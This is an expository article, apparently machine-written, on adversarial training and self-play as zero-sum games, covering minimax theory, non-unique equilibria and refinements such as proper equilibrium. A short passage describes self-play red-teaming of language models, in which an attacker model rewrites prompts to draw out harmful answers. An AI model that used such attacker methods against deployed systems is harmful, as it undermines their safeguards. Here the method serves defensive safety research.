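# Adversarial training as a zero-sum game: does a non-unique minimax equilibrium leave the trained defender undetermined?

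## Adversarial training and self-play written as games

In adversarial training, developers make a machine-learning model harder to fool by training it on inputs that an opponent has picked because the model fails on them. The opponent is usually another algorithm. For an image classifier, it alters each training picture slightly until the classifier mislabels it. For a language model, it writes prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. Self-play, best known from Go and chess programs, is a closely related method in which the learner's opponent is itself or an earlier version of itself.

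Researchers often describe adversarial training and self-play as two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's equal loss. The defender is the player that is deployed after training, and the attacker searches for inputs on which the defender fails. This description is appealing because a defender that has solved the game is guaranteed a minimum level of performance against every attacker the rules allow, including attackers it never met in training. But a game can have more than one solution, and then it is not obvious which model "the solution" refers to, or whether that matters.

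### Matching pennies

A very small game is enough to introduce the vocabulary. Two players, Even and Odd, each secretly turn a penny to heads or tails and then reveal it. If the pennies match, Even keeps both. If they differ, Odd does. Even's payoffs are:

| | Odd plays heads | Odd plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| Even plays heads | +1 | −1 |
| Even plays tails | −1 | +1 |

Odd's payoff in each cell is the same number with the sign reversed, so one table describes the whole game.

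A pure strategy is a single fixed choice of action, such as "always heads". A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over these choices, for instance heads with probability 0.7 and tails with probability 0.3. If Even plays heads with probability *p* and Odd plays heads with probability *q*, Even's expected payoff is (2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1).

A best response is a strategy that maximises a player's payoff against a given opponent strategy. Suppose Odd plays heads with probability *q* = 0.7. Even's payoff is then 0.4 × (2*p* − 1), which is largest at *p* = 1, so Even's best response is to play heads every time, earning 0.4 pennies a round on average. If Odd tosses a fair coin instead, Even's payoff is zero whatever Even does, so every strategy is a best response.

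Best responding is risky when the opponent can change. "Always heads" earns 0.4 against an Odd who leans towards heads, but loses a penny every round if Odd notices and switches to always playing tails. A more cautious player would judge a strategy by its worst-case payoff. For Even, this is −|2*p* − 1|, which is highest at *p* = ½, where it equals zero. The fair coin is therefore Even's minimax strategy, and it guarantees the value of the game, here 0, whatever Odd does.

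*Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (Cloud, Wang and Kerr, 2022) defines the exploitability of a strategy as the value of the game minus the strategy's worst-case payoff. Even's fair coin has exploitability 0. The 70–30 mixture has exploitability 0.4, since Odd can respond by always playing tails, and "always heads" has exploitability 1.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing its own strategy alone. Matching pennies has exactly one, in which each player chooses heads or tails with equal probability. No pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium, because the losing player would gain by switching.

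### Von Neumann's theorem

Now let the defender have any finite list of actions and the attacker another. Put the defender's payoffs in a matrix *A*, and write *x* and *y* for the two mixed strategies, so that the defender's expected payoff is *x*ᵀ*Ay*. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every such game has a single number *v*\* with

$$\max_x \min_y \; x^{\mathsf T} A y \;=\; v^* \;=\; \min_y \max_x \; x^{\mathsf T} A y .$$

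On the left, the defender commits to a mixed strategy first and the attacker replies with full knowledge of it. On the right, the attacker commits first. Moving second with that knowledge can never hurt, so the left side is at most the right side. Etessami (2026), in *2-Player Zero-Sum Games and the Minimax Theorem*, stresses to students the surprising result that the two sides are equal. When both players may randomise, neither is worse off for having to announce its probabilities first.

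Randomising is essential here. If Even and Odd may use only pure strategies, the left side for matching pennies is −1 and the right side is +1, because whoever shows a penny first loses it. With mixed strategies, both sides are 0.

Etessami also shows that a pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game exactly when both are minimax strategies, which is why people in the field use "equilibrium" and "minimax" almost interchangeably. The guarantee, though, comes from one player's strategy alone and holds whatever the other player does. For trained policies, *Approximate exploitability* (2020) states that an optimal policy receives, on average, at least the value of the game, *v*\*, against any opponent, so no attacker can push the defender's average payoff below *v*\*.

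For a small matrix, finding such a strategy is routine. The defender chooses probabilities that maximize *v*, the lowest expected payoff against any pure action of the attacker. This is a linear program, a type of problem with well-understood algorithms. In matching pennies, the expected payoffs against the attacker's two actions are 2*p* − 1 and 1 − 2*p*, and the lower of the two is highest when both are zero. The maximum value of *v* is unique, though a player may have several strategies that attain it.

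### The formula for adversarial training

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training the form that most later work starts from:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

Here *x* is an input such as an image, *y* is its correct label (the letters no longer stand for strategies), and 𝒟 is the distribution the data come from. The network's parameters are θ, and the loss *L* measures how wrong its answer is. The attacker may add any perturbation δ from an allowed set 𝒮. In the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, 𝒮 contains every perturbation that changes each pixel by at most a fixed amount ε. The inner maximization is the problem of attacking a given network, and the outer minimization is the problem of training a network so that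 the worst allowed attack causes as little loss as possible.

One step of training goes like this:

1. Take a small batch of labelled images.
2. Attack the current model on each of them. Start from a random allowed perturbation, compute how the loss changes with each pixel, and nudge every pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss. If the total change leaves the allowed set, bring it back to the nearest allowed point. Repeat. This is projected gradient descent, or PGD. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues used 40 rounds with steps of 0.01 and a budget of 0.3, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.
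3. Hold the perturbations fixed, compute how the loss on the attacked images changes with the parameters θ, and move θ a little way in the direction that lowers it.

Then the next batch comes, and the attack starts again against a slightly different model.

The justification for ignoring, in the third step, the fact that a new model would face a new attack is Danskin's theorem. It states that, under suitable conditions, the gradient of a maximum is the ordinary gradient taken at the point where the maximum occurs. Real networks do not meet those conditions, since their loss is not smooth everywhere and the attack finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge this, but report that the loss on attacked images still fell steadily in their experiments.

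With ordinary training, the MNIST network classified 99.2% of clean test images correctly, but only 6.4% after a simple one-step attack had altered them. The adversarially trained network scored 98.8% on clean images, 93.2% against the 40-step attack from one starting point, and 89.3% against 100 steps with 20 restarts. The drop between the last two figures shows that accuracy depends on how strong the attack is. Any attack gives only a lower bound on the inner maximum, so measured accuracy is an upper bound on accuracy against the worst allowed perturbation. Exploitability has the same problem outside toy games, because measuring it exactly requires the attacker's true best response.

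The formula is still in use. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) starts from the same objective but uses a training procedure that takes less computation, and *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) lists adversarial training among the most effective defences.

*Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) formulates adversarial training of linear classifiers as a zero-sum game. The attacker's action is a rule that assigns a perturbation to every data point, and the defender's action is a classifier. The attacker's payoff is the expected loss on the perturbed data plus a term that penalises large weights, and the defender's payoff is the negative of this sum. Training is then a sequence of alternating best responses, in which the attacker responds to the latest classifier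 and the defender responds to the latest attack. In practice both responses are approximate, because gradient methods rarely reach the optimum.

Adversarial training is not exactly like matching pennies, because the order of the minimum and the maximum makes the attacker move second. The tutorial *From adversarial examples to training robust models* explains that this amounts to assuming an attacker who knows all the parameters and can tailor the attack to them. A single network with fixed parameters is a pure strategy, so the defender is roughly like an Even who has to show the penny first. Von Neumann's theorem covers finite games with mixed strategies, so it does not by itself establish that the defender loses nothing by moving first in this game. Extensions of the theorem cover many infinite games whose payoffs are convex for one player and concave for the other, but Balcan and colleagues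 point out that even their linear game falls outside that class.

### Self-play

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, define self-play as training in which an agent interacts with copies or past versions of itself. *Beyond Games* (2023), a review of systems that combine neural networks with tree search, found that the term has no accepted standard definition and that some papers claimed to use self-play without any obvious opponent. The idea is clear enough when there are two players.

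AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, is the textbook example of self-play. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes the program as playing games against itself, using a neural network together with a search through possible continuations. The network learns from training examples that the search has improved, then plays the next round of games. The program needs no human opponent, and its opponent improves at the same pace as it does.

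Go is symmetric if the players draw lots for colour. In a symmetric zero-sum game, both players can guarantee themselves the same amount, and since the two amounts must sum to zero, the value is zero. The value is therefore known before self-play begins, but the learner still has to find a strategy that guarantees it. A tie against a copy of itself doesn't show that it has found one. In rock-paper-scissors, two players who always choose rock tie every game, but their strategy loses to paper.

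Designers also have to decide which past versions of a learner it should play against. In Zhang and colleagues' general scheme, the algorithm keeps a population of policies, trains a new one against opponents sampled from that population, adds the new policy, and then updates how opponents are sampled. Training only against the latest copy is the simplest choice, but it can make the learner cycle through strategies in games like rock-paper-scissors.

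Self-play and adversarial training overlap when one model takes both roles. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, train a single language model as both attacker and defender. As attacker, it rewrites a starting prompt to make it trickier, and as defender, it answers the result. In the basic version of their game, a reward model gives the exchange a score between −1 and +1, which the defender tries to raise and the attacker tries to lower. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) instead trains two separate models, on the argument that shared parameters can entangle the two objectives and produce, for example, an attacker that refuses to write harmful prompts. Sharing parameters does not determine whether the game is zero-sum.

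### What "undetermined" can mean

Someone who worries that a non-unique equilibrium leaves the trained defender undetermined could be worried about three different things.

The worry may be that equilibria differ in the worst-case payoff they guarantee the defender, so that an unlucky developer could get a weaker guarantee.

The question may instead be about behaviour, meaning which label the classifier gives each picture or which answer the language model gives each prompt. This includes behaviour on inputs that a competent attacker would never choose, which make up nearly all of what most users enter.

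The question may instead be whether a training run will end somewhere predictable when the developer fixes the algorithm, starting point and stopping time but leaves some things, such as the order of the batches, to chance. The run need not end at an equilibrium.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. In the linear game of Balcan and colleagues, every equilibrium gives the same classifier, but they prove that alternating best responses can fail to converge. Conversely, a game might have many minimax strategies, while a deterministic algorithm started from the same place reaches the same one every time.

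The distinction also helps in reading formal results about trained models. Liu and colleagues prove that if their attacker and defender reach a Nash equilibrium, the defender's response to any prompt is safe according to the reward model, provided that a plain refusal scores zero. The equilibrium condition concerns the training run, and the conclusion concerns the guarantee. The model's actual reply to an ordinary question is a matter of behaviour.

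## What the minimax theorem fixes and what it leaves free

Von Neumann's theorem fixes the payoff that a minimax strategy guarantees, but it constrains the strategy itself much more loosely. Writing the defender's problem as a linear program shows the difference most clearly.

### The defender's linear program

Write *a*ᵢⱼ for the defender's payoff when its pure strategy *i* (a row of *A*) meets attack *j* (a column). Written out in full, the defender's program is

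$$\max_{x,\,v}\; v \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i x_i a_{ij}\ge v \;\text{ for every attack } j,\qquad \sum_i x_i=1,\qquad x_i\ge 0 .$$

The defender's expected payoff must be at least *v* against each pure attack, which gives one constraint per pure attack. These constraints also cover mixed attacks, because the payoff against a mixed attack is a weighted average of the payoffs against pure ones and so can't be lower than the smallest of them.

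The attacker has a mirror-image program, which is to choose probabilities *y*ⱼ that minimize a number *w*, subject to no row earning the defender more than *w*. Von Stengel (2022), in *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality*, derives the minimax theorem from this pair of programs. If *x* guarantees the defender at least *v*, and *y* holds the defender to at most *w*, then *v* ≤ *x*ᵀ*Ay* ≤ *w*. By the duality theorem of linear programming, the largest possible *v* equals the smallest possible *w*. To confirm that a given *x* and *y* are both minimax strategies, we only need to check that *x* guarantees the defender the same number that *y* holds the defender to, without searching through other strategies.

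The value *v*\* is the maximum of *v*, so it is unique, and every minimax strategy has *v*\* as its worst-case payoff. A developer who has found one minimax defender therefore can't get a better guarantee by switching to another.

The optimal set consists of the strategies *x* that satisfy the constraints when *v* = *v*\*. Finitely many linear inequalities define this set, and it is bounded because its coordinates are probabilities, so it is a convex polytope: a single point, a line segment, a polygon, or a higher-dimensional solid with flat faces. It is convex because if two strategies each earn at least *v*\* against every attack, so does any mixture of them. A zero-sum game therefore has either one equilibrium or infinitely many, as Brandl (2016) points out in *The Distribution of Optimal Strategies in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*.

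The optimal set has finitely many corners. Raghavan's *Zero-Sum Two-Person Games* presents a 1950 result of Shapley and Snow that ties each pair of corners, one for each player, to a square submatrix of the payoff matrix, at least when the value is not zero. In principle, one could list all the corners by going through the square submatrices.

### Interchangeability

If there are many equilibria, a defender might seem to need to know which one the attacker has in mind. In a zero-sum game that isn't so. Suppose (*x*, *y*) and (*x*′, *y*′) are both equilibria, and write *u* for the defender's payoff. Then

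$$u(x,y)\;\ge\; u(x',y)\;\ge\; u(x',y')\;\ge\; u(x,y')\;\ge\; u(x,y).$$

Each step uses the fact that neither player gains by being the only one to deviate from an equilibrium. The defender does not gain by switching from *x* to *x*′ against *y*, and the attacker, who wants *u* to be low, does not gain by switching from *y*′ to *y* against *x*′. The last two steps are the same with the two equilibria swapped. The chain starts and ends with the same payoff, so all four payoffs are equal.

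The pair (*x*, *y*′) is also an equilibrium, because neither player gains by deviating. The defender cannot gain because *x* earns *u*(*x*′, *y*′) against *y*′, and no other strategy earns more. The attacker cannot gain because *y*′ holds *x* to *u*(*x*, *y*), and no other attack pushes it lower. *Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Matrix Games Repeated Until Collision* (2023) contains this argument for general strategy sets. The argument does not require a finite number of actions.

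Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, study how police and air marshals should randomise their patrols. For them, interchangeability matters because it removes the defender's equilibrium selection problem. The defender can solve its own linear program without solving the attacker's, and the resulting strategy will be in equilibrium with whatever minimax strategy the attacker has picked. This guarantee doesn't extend to games where the players' interests are not opposed, such as two drivers choosing which side of the road to use, who need to settle on the same equilibrium.

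This means that developers could pair a minimax defender from one training run with a minimax attacker from another and still have an equilibrium. Every minimax defender scores exactly *v*\* against every minimax attacker, so developers cannot use such an attacker to distinguish between minimax defenders, however differently they behave elsewhere.

### A game that leaves the defender free

The following game has a defender with two pure strategies and an attacker with three. The entries are the defender's payoffs.

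| | a1 | a2 | a3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| D2 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Let the defender play D1 with probability *p*. Its expected payoffs against a1, a2 and a3 are −1, 1 − *p* and *p*. The linear program is to maximize *v* subject to *v* ≤ −1, *v* ≤ 1 − *p* and *v* ≤ *p*. Since *p* and 1 − *p* are never negative, only the first constraint matters. The value of the game is −1, and every *p* from 0 to 1 attains it.

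The attacker, by contrast, has only one optimal strategy. If it plays the three attacks with probabilities *y*₁, *y*₂ and *y*₃, then D1 earns −*y*₁ + *y*₃ and D2 earns −*y*₁ + *y*₂. Holding both to −1 requires *y*₁ = 1, so the attacker must always play a1. The equilibria are therefore a1 paired with any mixture of D1 and D2.

D1 and D2 offer the same guarantee, and in equilibrium they receive the same payoff every time. One does better by a full point against a2, and the other does better by a full point against a3. A minimax attacker never plays a2 or a3, so the minimax criterion can't determine whether D1 or D2 is better. Choosing between them requires another criterion, such as a guess about the mistakes a less capable attacker would make.

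The minimax strategy is not unique because of a1, which hurts every defender equally. Without a1, the game is a version of matching pennies with value ½, and the defender must mix equally. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (Moon, 2026) generalizes this by adding to any game an attack that yields the same payoff *c* whatever the defender does, with *c* below the old value. The new value is then *c*, and every strategy that used to guarantee at least *c* is now minimax.

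Replacing both −1s in the D1/D2 game with *c* shows this effect. If *c* is above ½, the attacker ignores a1 and the defender must play *p* = ½. At *c* = ¼, the minimax strategies are all those with *p* between ¼ and ¾. At *c* = 0 or below, every strategy is minimax. The worse the unavoidable attack, the less the equilibrium determines about how the defender handles the avoidable ones. This is a problem for anyone who hopes a minimax defender will respond sensibly to every attack, because a single attack that no defence can mitigate can make every strategy minimax.

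### How large the optimal set is

A simple equation links the freedom of the two players. Let *k* be the number of a player's pure strategies that appear with positive probability in at least one of its minimax strategies, and let *d* be the dimension of its optimal set (0 for a point, 1 for a segment, and so on). Then

$$k_{\text{defender}} - d_{\text{defender}} \;=\; k_{\text{attacker}} - d_{\text{attacker}} .$$

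Shapley, Karlin and Bohnenblust (1949) proved this in a RAND working paper, *Solutions of Discrete, Two-Person Games*. Most people cite the 1950 version, which lists the names as Bohnenblust, Karlin and Shapley. In the D1/D2 game, the defender uses two pure strategies and has a segment of minimax strategies (dimension 1), while the attacker uses one pure strategy and has a single minimax strategy (dimension 0), so the equation becomes 2 − 1 = 1 − 0.

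The proof comes down to the rank of a matrix.

1. Subtract *v*\* from every payoff. This changes nobody's minimax strategies and makes the value zero.
2. Delete the rows and columns that no minimax strategy uses, and call the remaining matrix *B*.
3. Every minimax strategy of the defender earns exactly zero against each remaining attack, so it satisfies *x*ᵀ*B* = 0.
4. Some minimax strategy puts positive weight on every remaining row and earns strictly more than zero against every deleted attack. A small enough step away from it, in any direction that keeps *x*ᵀ*B* = 0 and keeps the probabilities summing to one, lands on another minimax strategy.
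5. The solutions of *x*ᵀ*B* = 0 form a space of dimension *k* − rank *B*, and the requirement that probabilities sum to one removes one dimension. So *d* = *k* − rank *B* − 1.

The same calculation on the columns gives the attacker's *d*, and a matrix has the same rank by rows as by columns. (Raghavan gives a similar proof but counts the dimension of the space that the optimal strategies span, which is one higher, so for him the example reads 2 − 2 = 1 − 1.)

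Rearranging the equation shows that the defender's optimal set has dimension at least *k*(defender) − *k*(attacker). For example, if the attacker's only minimax strategy is a single attack, and ten of the defender's policies each appear in some minimax strategy, the defender's optimal set has nine dimensions. In general, the defender has the most freedom when many policies work equally well against a few decisive attacks.

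If both players have unique minimax strategies, the two *d*s are zero and both players must use the same number of pure strategies. Raghavan describes a guessing game in which this happens. One player picks a card numbered 1, 2 or 3, and the other guesses it with the help of "high" and "low" hints, then pays one unit per guess. The value of the game is 9/5. Each player uses three pure strategies. The picker chooses the three cards with probabilities 2/5, 1/5 and 2/5, and the guesser mixes three of the five sensible guessing plans with probabilities 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5.

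The dimension relation is also nearly the only restriction on the optimal sets. Shapley and colleagues showed how to construct a game whose optimal sets are any two polytopes that satisfy the relation, provided each player has enough spare actions. The spare actions are needed to bound the other player's optimal set. In the *c* = ¼ version of the D1/D2 game, for example, a2 and a3 never appear in a minimax attack, but they limit the defender's optimal *p* to the range from ¼ to ¾. So knowing only that a game is finite and zero-sum rules out very little about the shape of the defender's optimal set.

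### When the minimax strategy is unique

*A Necessary and Sufficient Condition for Uniqueness of Optimal Strategies* (Hoffman and Millham, 1968) gives the exact condition under which a player has only one minimax strategy. For a minimax strategy *x* of the defender, the test compares mixtures of pure strategies inside and outside each group of the pure strategies that *x* uses. If, for some group, a mixture inside it and a mixture outside it earn the same payoff against every attack that appears in at least one of the attacker's minimax strategies, then *x* is not unique; otherwise, *x* is the defender's only minimax strategy.

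If the two mixtures exist, the defender can move a little weight from one to the other without changing its payoff against the attacks that matter, which gives it a second minimax strategy. Conversely, if there are two different minimax strategies, the pure strategies that lose weight in going from one to the other form the first mixture, and those that gain weight form the second. In the D1/D2 game, only attack a1 matters, and D1 and D2 both earn −1 against it, so the defender can shift weight between them. Without a1, the attacks that matter are a2 and a3. D1 then earns 0 against a2 and 1 against a3, while D2 earns 1 and 0, so any shift in weight would change the defender's payoffs.

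Brandl proves a related result that is easier to apply when one equilibrium is already known. If an unused action does exactly as well as the actions in use, the game has other equilibria. At the equilibrium (D1, a1), the unused D2 does as well as D1, so the equilibrium is not unique.

All of these conditions require payoffs to coincide exactly, which is rare among arbitrary numbers. Shapley and colleagues proved that the payoff matrices with a unique solution for both players form a dense and open set, which means that an arbitrarily small change to any matrix can produce one with a unique solution, and that a small enough change to such a matrix preserves uniqueness. Their argument for density shows that if two different minimax strategies exist, some matrix built from the payoffs must have a determinant of zero. This happens with probability zero if the entries come from a continuous probability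 distribution, so, as Moon notes, a randomly drawn game has a unique equilibrium. In this sense, almost every payoff matrix determines the defender completely.

There are two technical reasons to be careful with this result before asking whether real payoffs look random.

The openness part requires both players' strategies to be unique. Viossat (2009), in *Is Having a Unique Equilibrium Robust?*, shows that uniqueness for one player alone can vanish under an arbitrarily small change to the game. In the D1/D2 game with *c* = ½, for example, the defender must play *p* = ½, but the attacker can play a1, mix a2 and a3 equally, or combine these two strategies in any proportion. If *c* is lowered to 0.49, the defender can choose any *p* from 0.49 to 0.51. When both players' strategies are unique, in the setting of *Thompson Sampling for Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2026), the game restricted to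 the actions in use still has a unique equilibrium after small errors in its payoffs, and that equilibrium shifts continuously with the errors.

Near-ties are a more serious problem, because generic uniqueness rules out only exact ties, and near-ties leave the defender almost as free in practice. In the original D1/D2 game, changing D2's payoff against a1 from −1 to −0.99 makes D2 the unique minimax strategy, while changing it to −1.01 makes D1 the unique one. Both games satisfy the theorem, and in both the equilibrium determines the defender completely. But the two defenders' guarantees differ by only 0.01, while their payoffs against a2 and a3 still differ by a full point. In the −0.99 game, D1 has an exploitability of only 0.01, so any procedure that stops within 0.01 of the value could end up at D1, at D2, or anywhere between them. A developer whose payoffs come from noisy measurements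 may not even know which side of the tie the game is on.

### Why payoffs coincide in practice

"Almost every matrix" refers to matrices whose entries can vary independently. Payoffs in machine learning games are highly structured, and this structure produces exact ties that no realistic change would break.

In the simplest case, two rows of the matrix are identical, so the corresponding strategies tie against every attack. Moon uses this case to show that a tie-breaking rule can entirely determine a learner's choice between them. Neural networks have many such duplicates, because renumbering a network's hidden units changes its parameters but not what it computes. Those duplicates are harmless, but duplicates matter more when the payoff measures only part of what the defender does. If a reward model gives the same score to a curt refusal and a helpful explanation of why the request is a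 bad idea, then policies that differ only in this respect have identical rows, even though users would notice the difference. Perturbing the two rows separately, as the genericity argument requires, would mean changing what the reward model measures.

Win-or-lose scoring also creates ties because it allows only two payoffs. Ten attacks allow at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different records of wins and losses, so at least two of any 1,025 policies must have the same record. *Statistical Games* (2024) solves a very small game scored by winning rate and finds a continuous one-parameter family of equilibria.

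Coarse payoffs do not always have this effect, though. In a symmetric zero-sum game, both players have the same actions, and swapping roles reverses the sign of the payoff. *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality* (2026) recounts that the equilibrium of such a game is unique if every payoff between two different actions is an odd integer. This covers every symmetric win-or-lose game in which no two different actions draw, such as rock-paper-scissors. The proof uses the table of payoffs between the *k* actions that minimax strategies use, which has zeros on its diagonal and odd numbers elsewhere. Any table of this kind with an even number of rows has an odd, and therefore nonzero, determinant. So the table has rank at least *k* − 1, and the equations that minimax strategies satisfy have only one solution that is a probability distribution.

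The exception rarely applies to an attacker and a defender. The attacker usually writes prompts and the defender writes answers, so the game is not symmetric. Even in self-play, two copies of the same policy under different names would draw with each other, which the odd-integer condition forbids.

Sequential play is the third source of ties. A pure strategy in a sequential game is a complete plan, with an instruction for every situation, including those that the plan's own earlier moves rule out. A poker plan that always opens by betting with a jack still includes an instruction for playing a jack after passing. Changing that instruction changes no payoff, so the payoff matrix contains identical rows. Even when plans lead to different play, their payoffs are averages over the same short list of outcomes, so the matrix entries cannot vary independently.

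Kuhn poker, a standard three-card test game, shows that this freedom can lead to visibly different play. Each player antes one chip, receives a jack, queen or king, and may then pass or bet one more chip. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) lists the equilibrium strategies, which for the first player depend on a number α between 0 and 1/3. The first player opens with a bet with probability α when holding a jack, never with a queen, and with probability 3α with a king. If it passes with a queen and then faces a bet, it calls with probability 1/3 + α. The first player therefore never opens with a bet at α = 0, but at α = 1/3 it always bets its kings and bluffs with a third of its jacks. Both strategies lose an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand against the second player's only equilibrium strategy.

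The poker model that von Neumann and Morgenstern analysed in the 1940s, with random numbers for hands and a single bet size, also has a continuum of optimal solutions, according to *A Generalized Extensive-Form Fictitious Play Algorithm* (2023).

### Games with infinitely many actions

An attacker that can change pixels by any real number has infinitely many attacks, and much of the theory of finite games fails in that setting. Shapley and colleagues give an infinite game with a unique solution in which one player mixes two actions and the other uses one, which violates the dimension relation. Gale and Gross show in *A Note on Polynomial and Separable Games* that, on infinite strategy sets, any pair of finite mixtures, such as one over three actions and one over eight, is the unique solution of some game. An infinite game may not even have a value. If two players each name a whole number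 and the larger one wins, then whatever distribution one player announces, the other can name a number large enough to win almost every time.

Interchangeability still holds in infinite games that have equilibria, because its proof does not require finitely many actions. In one infinite setting, the defender is better determined than in any matrix game.

Suppose the defender chooses a point θ, such as a model's parameters, from a convex set, and an attack *a* then causes a loss *L*(θ, *a*), which is the attacker's payoff. Raghavan shows that if the loss is continuous and is convex in θ for every attack, and the strategy sets are closed and bounded, the defender has a pure minimax strategy, so it does not need to randomise. That strategy is also unique if the loss is strictly convex in θ for every attack, meaning that the loss halfway between any two different values of θ is strictly less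 than the average of the losses at those values.

To see why, let θ₁ and θ₂ be two different minimax choices with worst-case loss *w*, and let *a* be the worst attack on the point θ̄ halfway between them. Then

$$L(\bar\theta,a)\;<\;\tfrac12 L(\theta_1,a)+\tfrac12 L(\theta_2,a)\;\le\; w .$$

The midpoint would have a worst-case loss below *w*, which contradicts the assumption that *w* was the lowest achievable. Randomising between several values of θ cannot be optimal either, because their average has a strictly lower loss against every attack.

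This argument doesn't depend on the attacker's strategy, which need not be unique. Suppose the defender chooses a number θ between −1 and 1, and three attacks cause losses of (θ − 1)², (θ + 1)² and θ² + 1. The worst-case loss reaches its minimum of 1 only at θ = 0. The attacker can guarantee a loss of at least 1 by using the third attack, by mixing the first two equally, or by any combination of these. This reverses the D1/D2 situation, since the equilibrium determines the defender's strategy but not the attacker's.

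In a matrix game the expected payoff is linear in the defender's probabilities, so the loss midway between two strategies equals the average of their losses, and the loss is not strictly convex. Adding a squared penalty to a convex loss makes the total strictly convex. The linear game of Balcan and colleagues includes a penalty on large weights, and every equilibrium of that game gives the same classifier. A deep network's loss is not convex in its parameters, so the proof of uniqueness from strict convexity does not apply to it.

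## How equally safe strategies differ against an imperfect attacker

Every minimax defender earns exactly the game's value against every minimax attacker, so two minimax defenders can earn different amounts only if the attacker plays something else. Even then, they may earn the same amount. In matching pennies, Even could win every round against an Odd who always shows heads, but still earns zero on average by flipping a fair coin.

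Minimax defenders can earn different amounts only against mistakes, meaning attacks that no minimax attacker ever plays. Against any other attack, they all earn exactly the value. A minimax defender earns at least the value against every attack, so if it earned more against one attack in a minimax mixture, it would earn more than the value against the whole mixture, which is impossible. Raghavan proves the equalizer theorem, which states that if an attack yields exactly the value against every minimax defender, then some minimax attacker plays it with positive probability. Therefore, for each mistake, at least one minimax defender earns more than the value.

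In the D1/D2 game, a2 and a3 are mistakes, and D1 and D2 differ by one point against each. The game's value does not limit the size of this gap. If the two 1s in the payoff table were 1,000s, the value would still be −1 and both strategies would still be minimax, but they would differ by 1,000 points whenever the attacker played a2 or a3.

### Dominated strategies and trembling hands

Game theorists have proposed several criteria for choosing among equilibria, and the least controversial is to discard weakly dominated strategies. One strategy weakly dominates another if it earns at least as much against every attack and more against at least one. *Fast algorithms for finding proper strategies in game trees* (Miltersen and Sørensen, 2007) gives a small example. Player 1 can end the game immediately with a payoff of 0, or hand the move to player 2, who then chooses whether player 1 gets 0 or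 1. Both options guarantee player 1 the game's value of 0, but handing over the move earns 1 if player 2 makes a mistake. Ending the game is therefore weakly dominated, and player 1 has no reason to prefer it, but a linear program that only maximizes the guaranteed payoff may still return it.

Dominance doesn't help with D1 and D2, since each does better than the other against one of the mistakes.

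Reinhard Selten's trembling-hand perfection (1975) requires that a strategy still make sense when the opponent might make mistakes. The definition uses sequences of strategy pairs that approach an equilibrium, with both players giving every pure strategy positive probability in each pair. The equilibrium is perfect if, for at least one such sequence, each player's equilibrium strategy is a best response to the opponent's strategy at every step. In two-player games, this is equivalent to neither player's equilibrium strategy being weakly dominated, so it can't separate D1 from D2 either. D1 is the best response if the attacker mistakenly plays a3 more often than a2, D2 is the best response if a2 is the more frequent mistake, and every mixture of the two is a best response if the mistakes are equally likely. Since the definition allows any pattern of mistakes, every mixture of D1 and D2 satisfies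 it.

### Proper equilibrium

Roger Myerson's proper equilibrium (1978) restricts the slips by assuming that players try harder to avoid mistakes that hurt them more. For a small positive number ε, a pair of strategies is ε-proper if every pure strategy has positive probability and, whenever one pure strategy is a worse reply than another to the opponent's strategy, its probability is at most ε times the other's. A proper equilibrium is a limit of ε-proper pairs as ε goes to zero.

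This is enough to determine the defender in the D1/D2 game:

1. Suppose the defender plays D1 with probability *p* above ½. It earns 1 − *p* against a2 and *p* against a3, so a3 is the more expensive mistake for the attacker.
2. In an ε-proper pair, the attacker then plays a3 at most ε times as often as a2.
3. Against an attacker whose mistakes are nearly all a2, D2 is the better reply, because it earns 1 where D1 earns 0.
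4. The defender must therefore play D1 at most ε times as often as D2, which contradicts *p* > ½.

The same argument with the labels swapped rules out *p* < ½, so only the half-and-half mixture is left. Miltersen and Sørensen, in *Computing Proper Equilibria of Zero-Sum Games*, reach the same answer for a similar game. Alice guesses whether Bob's hidden penny shows heads or tails and wins it if she is right, but Bob can also "tease" her by hiding no penny. Bob's only minimax strategy is to tease, and Alice can then guess however she likes. In the only proper equilibrium, she guesses heads and tails equally often, as she would if Bob had hidden a penny.

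### Dresher's procedure

The mathematician Melvin Dresher had already described another way to choose among minimax strategies in a 1961 textbook on games of strategy. It needs no limits or infinitesimal probabilities. Let *O* be the defender's optimal set and *M* the set of the attacker's mistakes. Then solve

$$\max_{x\in O}\;\min_{j\in M}\;\sum_i x_i a_{ij}.$$

In this new zero-sum game, the defender may use only strategies that are minimax in the original game, and the attacker must make a mistake but may choose the one that reduces its payoff least. If several non-equivalent defender strategies solve the new game, the procedure keeps them, removes the attacks that are no longer mistakes in the new game, and solves again. It stops when all the remaining strategies give the defender the same payoff as one another against each remaining attack.

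For D1 and D2, *O* contains every mixture and *M* contains a2 and a3. The problem is to maximize the smaller of 1 − *p* and *p*, which gives *p* = ½. That defender earns ½ against either mistake, compared with a guarantee of only −1 in the original game. D1 and D2 could each earn as little as 0 against a mistake if played alone.

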